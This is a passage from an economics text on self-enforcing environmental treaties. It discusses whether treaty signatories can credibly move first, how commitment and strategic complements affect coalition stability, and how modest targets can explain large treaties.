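The practical importance of this case is uncertain. Finus and colleagues found no estimates of how countries' climate policies respond to one another in the model's strategic sense. In their simulations, stable treaties were still either small or of little benefit, unless abatement made adaptation more valuable instead of less. They found only one study claiming that abatement has this effect, and it concerned flood prevention along the Brahmaputra and Ganges.

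Leading makes more difference in other extensions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* adds world markets for fuel and consumer goods. It finds that stable treaties can be significantly larger when signatories lead, but that the larger membership does not cut emissions correspondingly more. In 2025, Sartzetakis studied countries that care about global norms. Under simultaneous play, norms reduce emissions without attracting more signatories. If the signatories lead, participation and emission cuts both increase.

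### Do treaty members move first?

All these results for leading treaties assume that signing gives a country the first move. Finus objects that it is unclear how signatories could commit themselves, why they should have an advantage over otherwise identical outsiders, and why a country should lose that advantage when it leaves.

Commitment is a more serious problem than the public nature of treaties suggests. With strategic substitutes, the members of a leading treaty gain by abating less than they would want to once the outsiders have acted. But treaties usually set minimum cuts. The Helsinki Protocol, for example, called for countries to reduce sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from their 1980 levels by 1993. Such a target does not prevent a country from cutting more, so it cannot commit members to abating less. With strategic complements, the members want to commit to more abatement, and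 a minimum cut can do that. Treaties are therefore more convincing as leaders under strategic complements, where leading does not increase participation.

In reply to the doubt about identical countries, Gilles and colleagues say that leadership by a coalition is natural in most applications and "has been observed" in public good, pollution and market games, but they give no evidence for this. Outsiders also have a reason to resist the coalition's lead. In the shared-resource game, each outsider loses 61 per cent of its payoff when a coalition of five leads. If outsiders can commit early too, they will not want to wait for the coalition.

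A large oil cartel facing many small producers is a more plausible leader than a group of identical countries, but even a cartel may be unable to commit to a plan for decades. Benchekroun, Elgersma and colleagues (2025), in *Leadership and Commitment in Oil Markets*, therefore compare simultaneous play with two kinds of leader, one that commits to its whole extraction plan at the start and one that can revise it. They find that leadership delays some of the smaller producers' extraction, which pollutes more than the cartel's.

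The result of the stability test depends heavily on the assumption that a country loses the lead when it leaves. A member of the coalition of five in the shared resource gets 12.5, and 10.0 if it leaves and becomes a follower. If it could instead keep its first move and choose at the same time as the remaining four, it would get 27.8, so it would leave. Under this rule, no coalition is stable, because members would leave any coalition of three or more and outsiders would join a coalition of two. The coalition of five would also break up if the departure made the remaining four lose their lead, because the leaver would again get 27.8.

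Large treaties exist, but they can be explained without assuming that signatories move first. Finus suggests that signatories may agree on a modest target instead of the one that maximises their total payoff. In the FAO's example, suppose that each signatory abates only 35 per cent of what a fully ambitious treaty of the same size would require. All ten countries then sign, because each gets 11,550 by staying and 11,540 by leaving. The total payoff is 115,500, about twice what the ambitious treaty of three countries achieves. Something must still keep the countries to the modest target, because once all ten have signed they could gain by raising it together. But the explanation fits the many treaties that require less than would maximise their members' total payoff.
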